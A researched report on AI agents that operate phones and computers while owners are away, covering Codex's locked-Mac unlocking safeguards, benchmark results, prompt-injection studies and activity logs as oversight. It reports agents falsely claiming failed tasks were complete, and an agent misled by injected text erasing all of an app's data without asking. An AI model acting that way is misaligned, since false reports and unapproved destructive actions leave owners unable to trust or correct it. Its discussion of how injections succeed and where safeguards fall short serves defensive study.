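OpenAI's descriptions don't specify how long a user had to be inactive before the agent paused. If the limit was one minute and the agent acted every 10 seconds, it could take about six more actions after the user walked out with the page still open. A 10-second limit would reduce that to one, but it would keep interrupting people who were quietly reading.

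Unlike a stop button, an automatic pause works even if nobody notices a problem. But it also stops tasks that are going well, so the owner may come back to an unfinished order.

### The cloud browser that replaced watch mode

Watch mode seems to have disappeared along with the products that used it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now begins by stating that the agent is no longer available, although it still describes watch mode further down. It also confirms that Operator's website has closed. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working.

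The replacement is a cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser can keep working after the user closes their computer or turns off their phone, and it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. The guide doesn't mention watch mode. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that it was dropping the rule, but it had warned in the ChatGPT agent system card that it might revisit the rule as other protections improved.

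The cloud browser can still do tasks in private accounts. OpenAI suggests using it to compare plans in a utility account, or to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software. A user could start either job on a phone and then switch the phone off.

Confirmations now provide much of the protection that watch mode used to, but they cover fewer actions. ChatGPT should ask before an action that is hard to reverse or that creates a commitment, such as a booking or payment. Watch mode covered everything the agent did on a sensitive site, including actions nobody had thought to list. For example, a prompt injection might make the agent copy a security code from an email into a web form. That involves no booking or payment, so it might not trigger a confirmation. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, though OpenAI considers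 this figure an underestimate.

Some of the cloud browser's other protections work whether or not the user is present. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* noted that ChatGPT asks by default before using a website, and that it still asks for separate confirmation before consequential actions on a site the user has allowed. When a site requires a sign-in, a second AI model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user's password goes to the remote browser without the agent seeing it. The sign-in lasts until it expires or the user clears it, so a later task can start already signed in to the account while the user is away.

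### How Codex unlocks a Mac

OpenAI built Codex mainly for programming, but on a Mac it can also operate ordinary apps by reading the screen, clicking and typing. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that Codex could do this after the Mac locked. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* reported that users could send it tasks from their phones. As heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* pointed out, users previously had to leave the Mac unlocked to direct Codex remotely. Any passing colleague can use an unlocked Mac on an office desk, so the feature improved security for people who already worked this way.

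OpenAI's user guide, *Computer Use*, describes the process. Suppose someone on a train asks Codex to use their Mac at the office to export a chart from a spreadsheet.

1. **Opting in.** The owner has already allowed Codex to record the screen and control apps, and has turned on locked use in its settings. Turning it on installs an authorisation plug-in, a component that takes part in the Mac's unlocking process.
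2. **Sending the task.** The Mac has locked, and the owner sends the request from a phone.
3. **Checking for an active task.** When Codex needs to open the spreadsheet, it checks whether the attempt to unlock the Mac belongs to an active, trusted "turn". A turn is the work that Codex does in response to one message.
4. **Unlocking.** If the check succeeds, Codex unlocks the Mac temporarily. The authorisation applies only to that attempt and soon expires. Outside this window, Codex refuses to unlock the Mac and leaves the owner to do it by hand.
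5. **Covering the displays.** Codex covers every connected display while the desktop is unlocked. MacRumors described a picture of the cover, which reads "Codex is Using Your Mac" and invites anyone nearby to press a key or click to unlock.
6. **Relocking.** If Codex detects input from the Mac's own keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again. It can't unlock it automatically after that until someone has unlocked it manually.

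Android's always-unlocked display leaves the rest of the phone locked, whereas Codex unlocks the Mac's real desktop and relies on covering it and relocking the Mac to keep other people out.

Local input, such as moving the mouse, let Operator continue in watch mode because it showed that the user was still there. On a locked Mac, the same input makes Codex stop, because the person at the computer may be a stranger.

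OpenAI initially excluded the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland from Codex's control of desktop apps, and therefore from locked use. In June 2026 a post on its forum, *Now in Europe*, announced that Codex could operate apps on Macs and Windows computers there. The post didn't mention locked use, but that may have become available at the same time, since the original restriction applied to all control of desktop apps.

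In November 2026, OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* still included a setting for locked use on Macs. By then the potential audience had grown well beyond programmers. OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* describes the update that turned the Codex app into the general ChatGPT app, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* suggests desktop control for everyday jobs such as starting a Spotify playlist.

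### Which threats the safeguards address

| Safeguard | Threat it addresses | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has to turn on locked use | Codex unlocks a Mac whose owner never agreed to it | The owner forgets that it is on |
| Codex checks for an active, trusted turn | Other software on the Mac uses the plug-in to unlock it | A thief starts a task from the owner's phone |
| The authorisation soon expires | A forgotten session leaves a way to unlock the Mac later | A long task gives Codex repeated reasons to unlock it |
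| Codex covers every display | A passer-by reads the owner's email | The agent makes a mistake that nobody can see |
| Local input relocks the Mac | A passer-by types or clicks in the owner's apps | A cleaner bumps the mouse and ends the task |

A stolen phone poses a risk because, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, users can reach Codex chats on their computer from the "Remote" tab of ChatGPT's mobile app. OpenAI doesn't describe what makes a turn "trusted". If a message from the owner's signed-in phone is enough, someone who snatches that phone while it is unlocked could put Codex to work on a Mac in another building without knowing the Mac's password. Codex would still be limited in which apps it can use, but the thief might be able to approve more apps from the same phone.

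An employer can stop staff from turning on locked use, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't affect anyone who has already turned it on. A company that banned it in November could still have Macs that unlock for Codex because employees turned it on in May and forgot about it. The company would have to find those Macs and turn the setting off on each one, or block desktop control altogether.

The expiry rule may also protect less than it seems to. It limits how long Codex has to unlock the Mac, but OpenAI doesn't specify how long the desktop can stay unlocked behind its cover afterward. MacRumors mentioned a new mode in which Codex works toward a goal for hours or days. If such a run counts as one active turn, the Mac could stay unlocked for much of the night.

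The relocking rule is deliberately oversensitive. If a cleaner bumps the mouse, the Mac relocks and the owner's task stops, perhaps for the whole day if the owner is on a train. Because the Mac can't distinguish a cleaner from a thief, this is reasonable when the only harm is a delayed chart.

### What can go wrong behind the cover

These safeguards control who can use the Mac and see its screen, but they don't check whether the agent is doing the right thing.

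Suppose the owner asks Codex to look up a supplier's prices on the web and enter them in a spreadsheet. The supplier's page contains a prompt injection with instructions to paste a confidential document into an online form. The owner has turned on locked use, the turn is active, the displays are covered, and nobody touches the keyboard. If the agent follows the injected instructions, the document leaks even though every safeguard in the table works as intended. A colleague at the next desk might have noticed the strange form on an ordinary screen, but here sees only a notice that Codex is using the Mac. The colleague would also be unable to see an accidental error, such as Codex overwriting last month's prices.

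OpenAI advises users to stay present when Codex deals with settings for accounts, security, privacy, networks, payments or credentials. It also advises them to avoid tasks that require secrets unless they are there to approve each step, and to cancel a task if Codex starts using the wrong window. This is good advice, but much of it is hard to follow away from the computer. A user could approve a step on the phone, but could catch the wrong window only if the phone showed it in time. OpenAI doesn't explain whether following a task from a phone counts as being present.

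Other limits offer more protection because they don't depend on the owner's attention. Codex can use only the apps the owner has allowed. It can't operate terminal apps or itself, log in as an administrator, or approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts. These limits make it hard for a prompt injection to get Codex to install software that needs an administrator's password. But they would do little to protect the confidential document if the owner had allowed both the browser and the app containing the document. Before leaving, the owner can reduce the danger by closing sensitive apps and removing apps Codex doesn't need from its always-allowed list.

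People will be tempted to leave anyway, as one OpenAI engineer's experience shows. 爱范儿's *洗个澡功夫，Codex替我跟售后把退款要了回来* (2026) reports that Jason Liu wanted a refund for a stolen parcel and faced a 25-minute wait for customer service. Liu told Codex to check the chat window every five minutes, switch to every minute once someone answered, and try to get the money back. By the time Liu had finished taking a shower, the refund had gone through. The story doesn't involve a locked Mac, and a failed refund request would have done little harm. But if the shop had asked for bank details, Codex would have been handling the kind of information OpenAI wants users to be present for.

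### Which safeguards would work on a phone

爱范儿 also reports that Codex can operate an iPhone through iPhone Mirroring, Apple's feature for using an iPhone from a Mac. OpenAI's guide to locked use doesn't mention whether this works when the Mac is locked.

A phone could easily adopt the opt-in. On Android, the assistant's developer currently chooses whether its display stays unlocked, and a separate setting would let the owner choose instead. The phone could also check for an active task, keeping the agent's display usable only while the agent was working on a request from the owner and closing it at the end. The authorisation would have to last the several minutes a grocery order takes, or the phone could renew it after each step.

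Covering the display would add little on Android, where the agent's virtual display is already out of sight, unless the owner had mirrored it to a laptop or a car.

Relocking after local input is much harder to transfer to a phone. If the owner of a locked Mac is away, a key press on it probably comes from someone else. On a phone, the input may be an accidental touch in a pocket, or the owner may be checking the time, silencing an alarm, answering a call or giving the agent instructions.

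A simple model shows how disruptive the Mac's rule could be. Suppose harmless touches happen at random, on average once every 10 minutes on a phone and once in an eight-hour day on an office Mac. These rates are hypothetical. The probability that a task finishes without interruption is:

**P = e^(−task length ÷ average time between touches)**

For a nine-minute task, that gives e^(−9/10), or about 41%, on the phone and e^(−9/480), or about 98%, on the Mac. The phone's owner could resume the task in seconds by unlocking the phone, but would first have to notice that the task had stopped.

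An Android phone may not need such a strict rule. A touch on the Mac is dangerous because the real desktop is unlocked behind the cover. On Android, touches on the lock screen shouldn't reach the agent's display, so the owner could answer a call while the grocery order continued. The phone could reserve the emergency stop for stronger signs of trouble, such as the sudden movement that Android's theft detection checks for. If someone unlocked the phone with the owner's fingerprint, the phone could show the agent's progress and let them decide whether to continue.

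OpenAI has not had to make Codex work on a device that has been put away. According to a press report reposted on longform.social, locked use doesn't work when a MacBook's lid is shut, because the computer enters a different sleep mode. Codex therefore can't operate apps on a closed laptop in a bag, which is the nearest equivalent to a phone in a pocket.

Watch mode could work better on a phone than it did in a browser, because pressing the power button is a clearer sign that the owner has stopped watching than a mouse that hasn't moved for a minute. When the owner locked the phone, it could pause the agent in email and banking apps but let it continue in a grocery app. The phone would need to keep the screen on while the owner was watching the agent, since many phones lock themselves after a short time without a touch. Someone would have to decide which apps were sensitive, and a grocery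 app with a home address and a saved card could reasonably count.

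## What tests show about phone agents that run with nobody watching

In standard tests of phone agents, a tester gives the agent an instruction, nobody helps while it works, and a program checks the result. The success rate is therefore a rough estimate of how often an agent would finish a job while its owner was away. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AndroidFlux* that most runs start from the phone's home screen. These tests therefore cover unattended operation but not a locked phone.

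### How the benchmarks score a task

AndroidWorld, the most widely used benchmark, has 116 task templates across 20 Android apps. A typical task is to send a text message or create a playlist, and the details change with each run. The agent gets a limited number of steps, about ten for a simple task. A program then checks the app's stored data to see whether the task was done, so an agent gets no credit for just reporting success.

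MobileWorld is harder than AndroidWorld. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* reports that MobileWorld tasks take an average of 27.8 steps, compared with 14.3 in AndroidWorld. The benchmark includes apps for shopping, workplace chat and social media, and about 62% of its tasks involve more than one app. Some tasks let the agent consult a user, but the scores below come from 117 tasks that the agent must do alone.

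### The best results in late 2026

Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent completes 82.1% of MobileWorld tasks within the usual 50 steps and 85.5% within 100, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). Progress has been fast, as the best agent that *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* tested, also in 2026, completed 51.9%.

AndroidWorld's leaderboard has near-perfect scores, but the agents were tested under different conditions. In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested several agents with the same AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the official step limits. Their own agent, also called Coati, installs as an Android app and succeeded on 86.5% of tasks over three trials. Its closest rival, Artemis, reached 77.6%, and two others reached about 59%, although these rivals' developers had reported scores of around 90% in their own tests.

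Ying and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The rivals' released versions allow up to about 120 steps, and several of their reported successes relied on access that an ordinary installed app doesn't have, such as writing directly to another app's private database. The extra steps may not matter to an owner who is away, because a slow agent can still finish before they return. Tests with strict limits may underestimate how useful some of these agents would be when unattended.

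Qwen-UI-Agent scores higher still on physical phones with live apps. It completed 92.2% of 409 everyday tasks in MobileWorld-Real, Alibaba's own benchmark, and 97.5% in AndroidDaily, a set of common errands. But Alibaba's real-phone system includes a "User Agent" that can supply missing information and confirm sensitive steps. MobileWorld-Real also excludes runs that failed because of problems such as an expired login or a network failure. Excluding them is fair when comparing AI models, but these problems would still leave an absent owner's errand unfinished.

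### How often something fails in a day

Even a high success rate produces regular failures for someone who delegates many tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its owner gives it ten independent tasks a day. The chance that at least one fails is:

**1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%**

The table applies the same calculation to other success rates:

| Success rate per task | Chance of at least one failure in ten tasks | Average failures in 30 days |
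|---|---|---|
| 82.1% (Qwen-UI-Agent on MobileWorld) | 86% | 54 |
| 86.5% (Coati on AndroidWorld) | 77% | 41 |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 40% | 15 |
| 97.5% (Qwen-UI-Agent on AndroidDaily) | 22% | 8 |
| 99% (hypothetical) | 10% | 3 |

Coati's failures clustered in particular tasks. If every task had the same 86.5% chance of success in each trial, Coati would have solved about 65% of them in all three trials, but it solved 81.9%. People with regular errands can therefore learn which ones to leave to the agent, though benchmark tasks don't represent a typical person's day.

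That experience may not carry over to a new app. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), the average success rate on a few contacts tasks was 84.6% in Google Contacts but 9.0% in one alternative app. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 100% to 50%. Each model made only six attempts per app at these tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is large.

### Failures that leave something behind

All failures count the same in a success rate. But an agent that gets stuck before adding anything to a grocery cart wastes some of its owner's time, while one that messages the wrong person or changes a setting creates a new problem that the owner may not know about.

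*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone with 28 apps. A program compared the phone's entire stored state before and after each run and flagged any change that the task didn't call for. Between 4.7% and 14.5% of runs had such a side effect, depending on the model. At the lowest rate, an owner who delegated ten independent tasks a day would have a 38% chance of at least one side effect each day.

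More capable models did not consistently cause fewer side effects. Among specialised open-source agents with similar success rates, the worst caused nearly twice as many as the best. The strongest model in the study completed only 58.8% of its tasks, and newer models may be more careful. In the count of side effects, a trivial change counts the same as a message to a stranger.

Simulated apps can also lack the safeguards of real ones. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example from Meituan, a Chinese app for food delivery and other services. In the real app, tapping the option to disable quick payment opens a confirmation. In a simulated copy they built using another group's approach, the same tap changed the setting immediately, yet the copy passed a check of the final result. An agent trained on that copy would get no practice at stopping for the confirmation.

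A test can count an unauthorised action as a success. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which is about agents that use software tools rather than phone screens, describes an agent that guesses which email the user meant and sends a message. A check of the final state may still mark the task complete because a message went out.

Agents also sometimes report success on tasks that failed, which is a problem for an owner who was away and has only the agent's report to rely on. In Ying and colleagues' AndroidWorld tests, 14.5% of the tasks that the agent FinalRun declared complete had failed, compared with 5.4% for Coati.

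When Coati's agent claims to have finished a task, another AI model compares the task with evidence recorded on the phone, including the last result screen from every app used. Over three trials, this check rejected 61 claims. The agent went on to complete 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21. False claims fell from 8.0% of all claims without the check to 5.4% with it, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

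The check can be wrong if it lacks the right evidence. In one run, an earlier version of Coati had to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a marketplace app. It hid one of six and reported the task as complete. The check passed it because the other five were further down the page and the check examined only the visible screen. Ying and colleagues fixed this by recording which items the agent had handled and whether it had reached the end of the list. If the check fails to run, Coati now reports the task as "unverified".

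Coati also checks the screen for mistakes before it taps buttons such as "Submit order" or "Pay". On a test phone, this stopped an order for two copies of an item when the user had asked for three. But a model that misreads the order could still let a mistake through.

### How often misleading content works

Ordinary benchmarks measure an agent's own mistakes, not its resistance to prompt injections and other misleading text. In *Hijacking JARVIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that resistance against attackers who could write a product description or a social media post but couldn't alter the app, the operating system or the agent.

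The researchers built a tool that inserted misleading text into parts of an app where outside content can appear. The tool changed both the screenshot and the text description of the screen that some agents read. They used it in 58 live tasks across eight apps. In a second test, they used screenshots from 14 commercial apps and asked AI models to choose the next action in 840 short tasks.

The live test covered seven agents, most of them with more than one AI model. When people had written the misleading text to suit the task, the agents followed it in 28.8% of cases on average, with rates from 17.0% to 47.4% depending on the agent and its model. Crude instructions unrelated to the task worked only 9.8% of the time.

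Attacks meant to make the agent end its task early worked most often, in 43.1% of cases with the tailored text. Attacks meant to make it tap something worked in 34.9%. Ending the task early might only delay a grocery order, but it is worse if the agent tells its owner that the order went through.

The most worrying example began with a request to delete one recipe. The agent read a false message that the task was impossible and concluded that the app was broken. It then opened the phone's settings and erased all the app's data, including every other recipe, without asking the user. The false message contained no instruction to erase anything, so a filter that checks only for dangerous commands might have missed it. Requiring approval before the agent erased data would have prevented the loss even if the agent believed the message.

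Liu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on ordinary phone tasks. Its accuracy without attacks rose from 32% to about 50%, but the share of attacks it followed also rose, from 28% to 46%. Training it on examples of attacks reduced that share to 33%, still above the original 28%.

These rates come from older models such as GPT-4o and are not estimates for today's phone agents. They also apply only when an agent encounters misleading text. The yearly risk depends on how often that happens:

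**successful attacks per year = tasks per year × share with misleading text × share of those that succeed**

Suppose an owner delegates ten tasks a day, or 3,650 a year, and one task in 1,000 contains misleading text posted by an attacker. At the average attack success rate of 28.8%, about one attack a year would succeed. A newer model that was fooled a tenth as often would reduce this to about one every ten years, but attackers could cancel out the improvement by posting ten times as much misleading text.

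Researchers still treated the threat as serious in 2026. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tests agents in real Android apps, combining five ways for malicious content to reach an agent with seven kinds of harm. In November, *MobileProbe* (2026) described it as established that such attacks are feasible and severe, and introduced an automated way to find places in apps where outsiders can insert content. Developers could use tools like this to test an agent in a new app before users let it run there unattended.

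### Training an agent to ask

Some of these failures happen because the agent carries on when it should ask for help. In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to ask the user when something has gone wrong on the device, the next action is sensitive, the instruction lacks information, or several options would fit. Otherwise, it should act by itself.

The researchers collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites. For each one, people labelled the situation and the correct action. Where a question was needed, they also wrote the question and a suitable answer. The training taught the model two skills together, deciding when and what to ask and using the answer to choose an action. A further round rewarded the model for getting both right.

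The best version of VeriOS-Agent chose the correct action in 73.83% of test cases, compared with 54.01% for the strongest existing model. This table compares it with the highest score among the 13 existing models in each situation:

| Situation | Best existing model | VeriOS-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | 21.43% | 73.21% |
| Several options would fit | 23.81% | 47.62% |
| Something has gone wrong on the device | 59.09% | 84.09% |
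| The next action is sensitive | 81.48% | 94.12% |
| Nothing unusual | 71.95% | 70.12% |

Asking the user helped most when the instruction lacked information, and it reduced accuracy only slightly in normal situations. But the test scored single steps, not whole errands, and an agent must get many steps right in a row to fill a cart. VeriOS-Agent still chose the wrong action more than half the time when several options would fit.

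Recognising when to ask the user remains difficult for phone agents. An earlier version of VeriOS-Agent identified the situation correctly in 80.21% of cases, while existing models did so in 46.52% to 60.96%.

### When nobody answers

VeriOS-Agent's procedure relies on the user answering its questions. A user in a meeting may not see a question for 40 minutes, leaving the agent to wait, guess or abandon the task.

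Waiting is the safest choice before an action that is hard to reverse. Qwen-UI-Agent is designed to require the user's confirmation for payments, bookings and messages, but it can do low-risk preparation first. In one demonstration, it detects that a flight has been cancelled, finds other flights and trains, works out which would arrive in time for a meeting, and leaves the booking decision to the user. The user can then decide quickly, though the last seat may have sold in the meantime. The agent should check the screen again before continuing, since prices and delivery times can change.

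The results for existing models in VeriOS give some idea of how badly guessing can go. When information was missing or several options would fit, those models chose the correct action at most 23.81% of the time. They weren't deliberately guessing after an unanswered question, so this is only indirect evidence. Whether a guess is worthwhile also depends on what a mistake would cost:

**guess if: chance of being wrong × cost of being wrong < cost of waiting**

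Suppose the agent has a 25% chance of choosing the wrong brand of milk, and replacing it before checkout would take 2 yuan worth of the owner's time. The expected cost is 0.5 yuan, so guessing makes sense if waiting would lose a delivery slot worth 20 yuan. For a non-refundable hotel room at 480 yuan, the same chance of error gives an expected loss of 120 yuan, so waiting is better unless the delay would cost more. These numbers are hypothetical, and an agent will rarely know them precisely. A simpler rule would let it guess only while the owner can still correct the choice, such as before it pays for the items in a cart.

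An agent can easily abandon a task if it has changed nothing, but otherwise the owner may want it to undo its work. In a related test, Lim and colleagues restored simulated Android phones to points just before and just after an agent's first mistake, then let agents continue. Restarting before the mistake rather than after it raised the success rate by 8.8 percentage points when the mistake came within the first three steps, but by only 3.4 points when it came after seven or more. By then, undoing one mistake often wasn't enough to finish the task.

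A simulated phone can return exactly to an earlier state, but a real one usually can't. To empty a cart or cancel a booking, the agent has to operate the app again, and it may make new mistakes. Lim and colleagues tested 16 systems on 80 cases in which the agent had to continue just after a first mistake. Thirteen of them completed the task less than half the time, and the best, MobileRun, succeeded in 67.5% of cases.

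An unfinished task can also leave lasting changes. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for older desktop software, checks for this because specialists in healthcare and administration warned that failed runs can alter files and records. But cleaning up can do more damage than the original problem: the agent that erased every recipe was trying to repair an app. If nobody answers, an agent should usually leave a half-filled cart as it is and tell the owner what is in it. It should undo a change only if it knows exactly what it changed and can reverse it without affecting anything else.

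## Activity logs as a substitute for watching

An owner who was away when an agent made a mistake may still learn about it from an activity log, a record of what the agent did. Logs suit unattended operation because the owner doesn't have to do anything while the agent works. Google plans to add an activity log to Android, though it will hold much less than a person watching the screen would see.

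### What Android shows and what Google has released

Android's Privacy Dashboard, introduced in Android 12, shows owners what data their apps have accessed. Google said in a May 2026 security post that the dashboard would "soon" list the AI assistants active in the past 24 hours and the apps they had used. Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* noted that this could cover any assistant, not only Gemini, and that Google had given no release date.

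An entry for the history appeared in a test version of Android the same month. 9to5Google's *Here’s everything new in Android 17 QPR1 Beta 2* reported that Google had renamed it from "Agent activity" to "AI assistant activity" and described the monitor as new in Android 17. But when the finished version came out in June, 9to5Google's *This is every new feature in Android 17* (2026) did not list it.

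At the end of August, a settings page named "Agents" appeared in a beta of Android 17's QPR2 update. According to Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026), the page is meant to list "agents that can access info or take actions within apps". It was still empty and prompted the user to install an agent. 9to5Google also found the page in the privacy controls.

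The Agents page would list assistants that can act, and the dashboard history would show which ones had acted. An owner could use the page to find a forgotten assistant that still has access to their apps, but not to see what it did last week.

Neither feature has clearly reached the public. On 30 October, Android Authority's *Android 17* (2026) listed the Agents page among the features missing from the stable release. QPR2 reached Pixel phones on 10 November, according to Bonggolto's *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (2026). HelenTech's *Google、Android 17 QPR2 を Pixel 向けに配信* (2026) listed its main changes as colour settings, status bar controls, audio broadcasts and better protection against phone scams. The status bar controls came from the same August beta as the Agents page, so the page may have arrived with them unnoticed. There is no sign that Google has released the 24-hour history.

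### A wrong address, from Friday to Monday

Suppose the history works as Google announced. At 6 p.m. on Friday, an owner asks an agent to reorder coffee beans from an online shop, then locks the phone. The agent changes the saved delivery address from 14 Mill Road to 41 Mill Road. A few minutes later, the owner approves the payment without noticing the change. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the shop emails the owner to say that the parcel is on its way to number 41.

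The owner opens the Privacy Dashboard 63 hours after the request. By then it goes back only to 9 a.m. on Sunday, and Friday's entry disappeared on Saturday evening. If the owner had looked on Saturday morning, the entry would have shown that the assistant had used the shop's app, but not whether it had placed the order correctly.

| Question | 24-hour list of apps, read on Saturday morning | 24-hour list of apps, read on Monday | Seven-day log of individual changes, read on Monday |
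|---|---|---|---|
| Did an assistant use the shop's app on Friday? | Yes | No record left | Yes |
| Did it change the address? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, from 14 to 41 |
| Did the owner ask for the change? | Unknown | Unknown | Known if the log includes the request |
| Could someone have changed it by hand? | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely if the log shows that the phone was locked |

A list of apps can still be useful. If Saturday's list showed that no assistant had used the shop's app, the owner could suspect a typing mistake of their own or another member of the household. The list would also show if an assistant had opened a banking app during a coffee order. But nothing seemed wrong on Saturday, so the owner had no reason to look.

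A longer history would solve part of the problem, and Android already has one for ordinary permissions such as location. PhoneArena's *Google is now rolling out a Privacy dashboard feature* reported that owners can switch between a 24-hour and a seven-day view. If an owner checks at regular intervals, the share of agent activity they have a chance to see is:

**the smaller of: 1, and length of history ÷ time between checks**

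If the activity log keeps 24 hours of history, an owner who checks once a week would see one day in seven, or 14% of the activity. With a seven-day history, the same owner would see all of it. An owner who checks every 30 days would see 3% with the 24-hour history and 23% with the seven-day history.

### The argument for relying on a log

To replace a person who watches, a log has to lead to the mistake being put right. That takes four things:

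1. The record is complete, and the agent cannot alter it.
2. Someone reads it.
3. The reader recognises the error.
4. The error can still be undone.

If any one of them fails, the log doesn't correct that mistake, although it may still be worth having for other reasons.

### Whether the record is complete

An agent's log of its own work can be wrong, like the one that miscounted the items in the pizza order. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that many agents write a summary at the end of a task, and considers what those summaries contain before considering how people read them.

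A summary can also mislead by leaving things out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked their first 12 participants to have an agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. When the agent couldn't find the youth price, it usually estimated one. This happened in six attempts, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

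A record made by the operating system would be harder for the agent to distort. In Android's Computer Control framework, the central system process manages the agent's session, so it could record each tap and screen without relying on the agent's account. Google didn't specify in its announcement whether the dashboard history will work this way.

Even an accurate record kept by the phone could have gaps. Gemini uses a direct connection for some services, and Gemini Tasks runs on Google's servers. If an agent changed the address in either of these ways, it would never open the shop's app on the phone, so a list of apps used might not show the change. A complete list of taps has a different weakness, because the owner can learn almost nothing from an entry like "tapped the lower right of the screen at 6:04."

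The agent must also be unable to delete its own log. The agent that deleted every recipe in an earlier test did so by opening the phone's settings, where a log's delete button might well be. Android's August beta included a separate log of data leaving Private Compute Core, the protected area where some of the phone's AI features run. Owners can download or delete that log, according to Android Authority's *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside your phone* (2026). Owners should have the same control over a log of agent actions, but Android could require a PIN to delete entries and record each deletion. It could also block agents from that part of the settings.

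### Whether anyone reads it

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often people open Android's Privacy Dashboard. The nearest evidence comes from people using agents at work or in a study, who had more reason to check than someone making a small purchase such as a coffee.

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study checked the agent's work selectively. Four of the 12 focused on the final result rather than the record of steps, and four looked further only when something in the result seemed wrong. Three had doubts about what the agent had done but decided not to check. One of them noticed that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Another said it was hard to go back to a record after not checking it immediately. Phone owners who return hours later are in the same position.

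Software developers behave similarly. Dhanorkar interviewed 17 of them, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. The sample is narrow, since twelve worked for the same company. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the work easier to review. Phone errands are small too, but checking code is part of a developer's job, and few people will treat checking a grocery order as a job.

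The best data on how habits change with experience comes from Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

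Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one in advance. Once they stop approving each action, they have to step in when the agent goes wrong. The figures don't prove that trust alone caused the change. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, acknowledges that some users may be adjusting the settings to suit a preference they already had. The approval data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

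These users are mostly programmers, who can often test the agent's code or restore an earlier version. Still, the pattern is a warning for phones. The experienced users stopped approving each step but kept interrupting, which requires following the work. A phone owner who chooses "Always allow" and puts the phone in a pocket gives up both. The log then has to replace both approval and interruption, but the owner has less reason to open it as their trust grows.

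### Whether a reader recognises the mistake

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study resembles the situation of an owner who comes back to a finished task. The 12 participants were employees of a large technology firm, and eight of them had taken part in the first study. They had to imagine that they had asked an agent a question, left, and returned to find an answer. They then judged whether the answer was correct or chose "insufficient information".

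The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, with a list of the agent's assumptions. Each came with highlighted screenshots, and participants could always consult the full record. For each kind of summary, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one.

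| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Answer with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so they are rough. The three summaries also came with different questions, some of which may have been harder than others. But even with the best summary, participants who knew their job was to find mistakes missed about a third of the wrong answers.

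Participants most often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps followed from the plan and seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". Others were reassured because the summary offered evidence, or didn't open all the screenshots when there were several. An agent that changes an address also follows sensible steps. It opens the account, goes to the delivery page, enters a number and saves it. If it gets one detail wrong, a log that presents the steps clearly may make the mistake easier to overlook.

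In a third study, also with 12 people, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. They measured its effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants found errors faster (*g* = 0.65), but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

An agent used at home that does ten tasks a day and succeeds at 95% of them would produce about 15 failures and 285 successes in 30 days. A reader who performed as the participants did with the flowchart would miss about nine of the failures and wrongly doubt about 24 of the successes. With the list of requirements and assumptions, the reader would miss about five failures.

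The time is harder to accept, because ten log reviews a day at 6.5 to 8.7 minutes each would take 65 to 87 minutes. Participants were thinking aloud and answering research questions, so a grocery order should be quicker to check. But Gemini took nine minutes to order dinner in the review mentioned earlier, and an owner who spent even half that time on the log would lose much of the benefit of leaving the phone to work alone.

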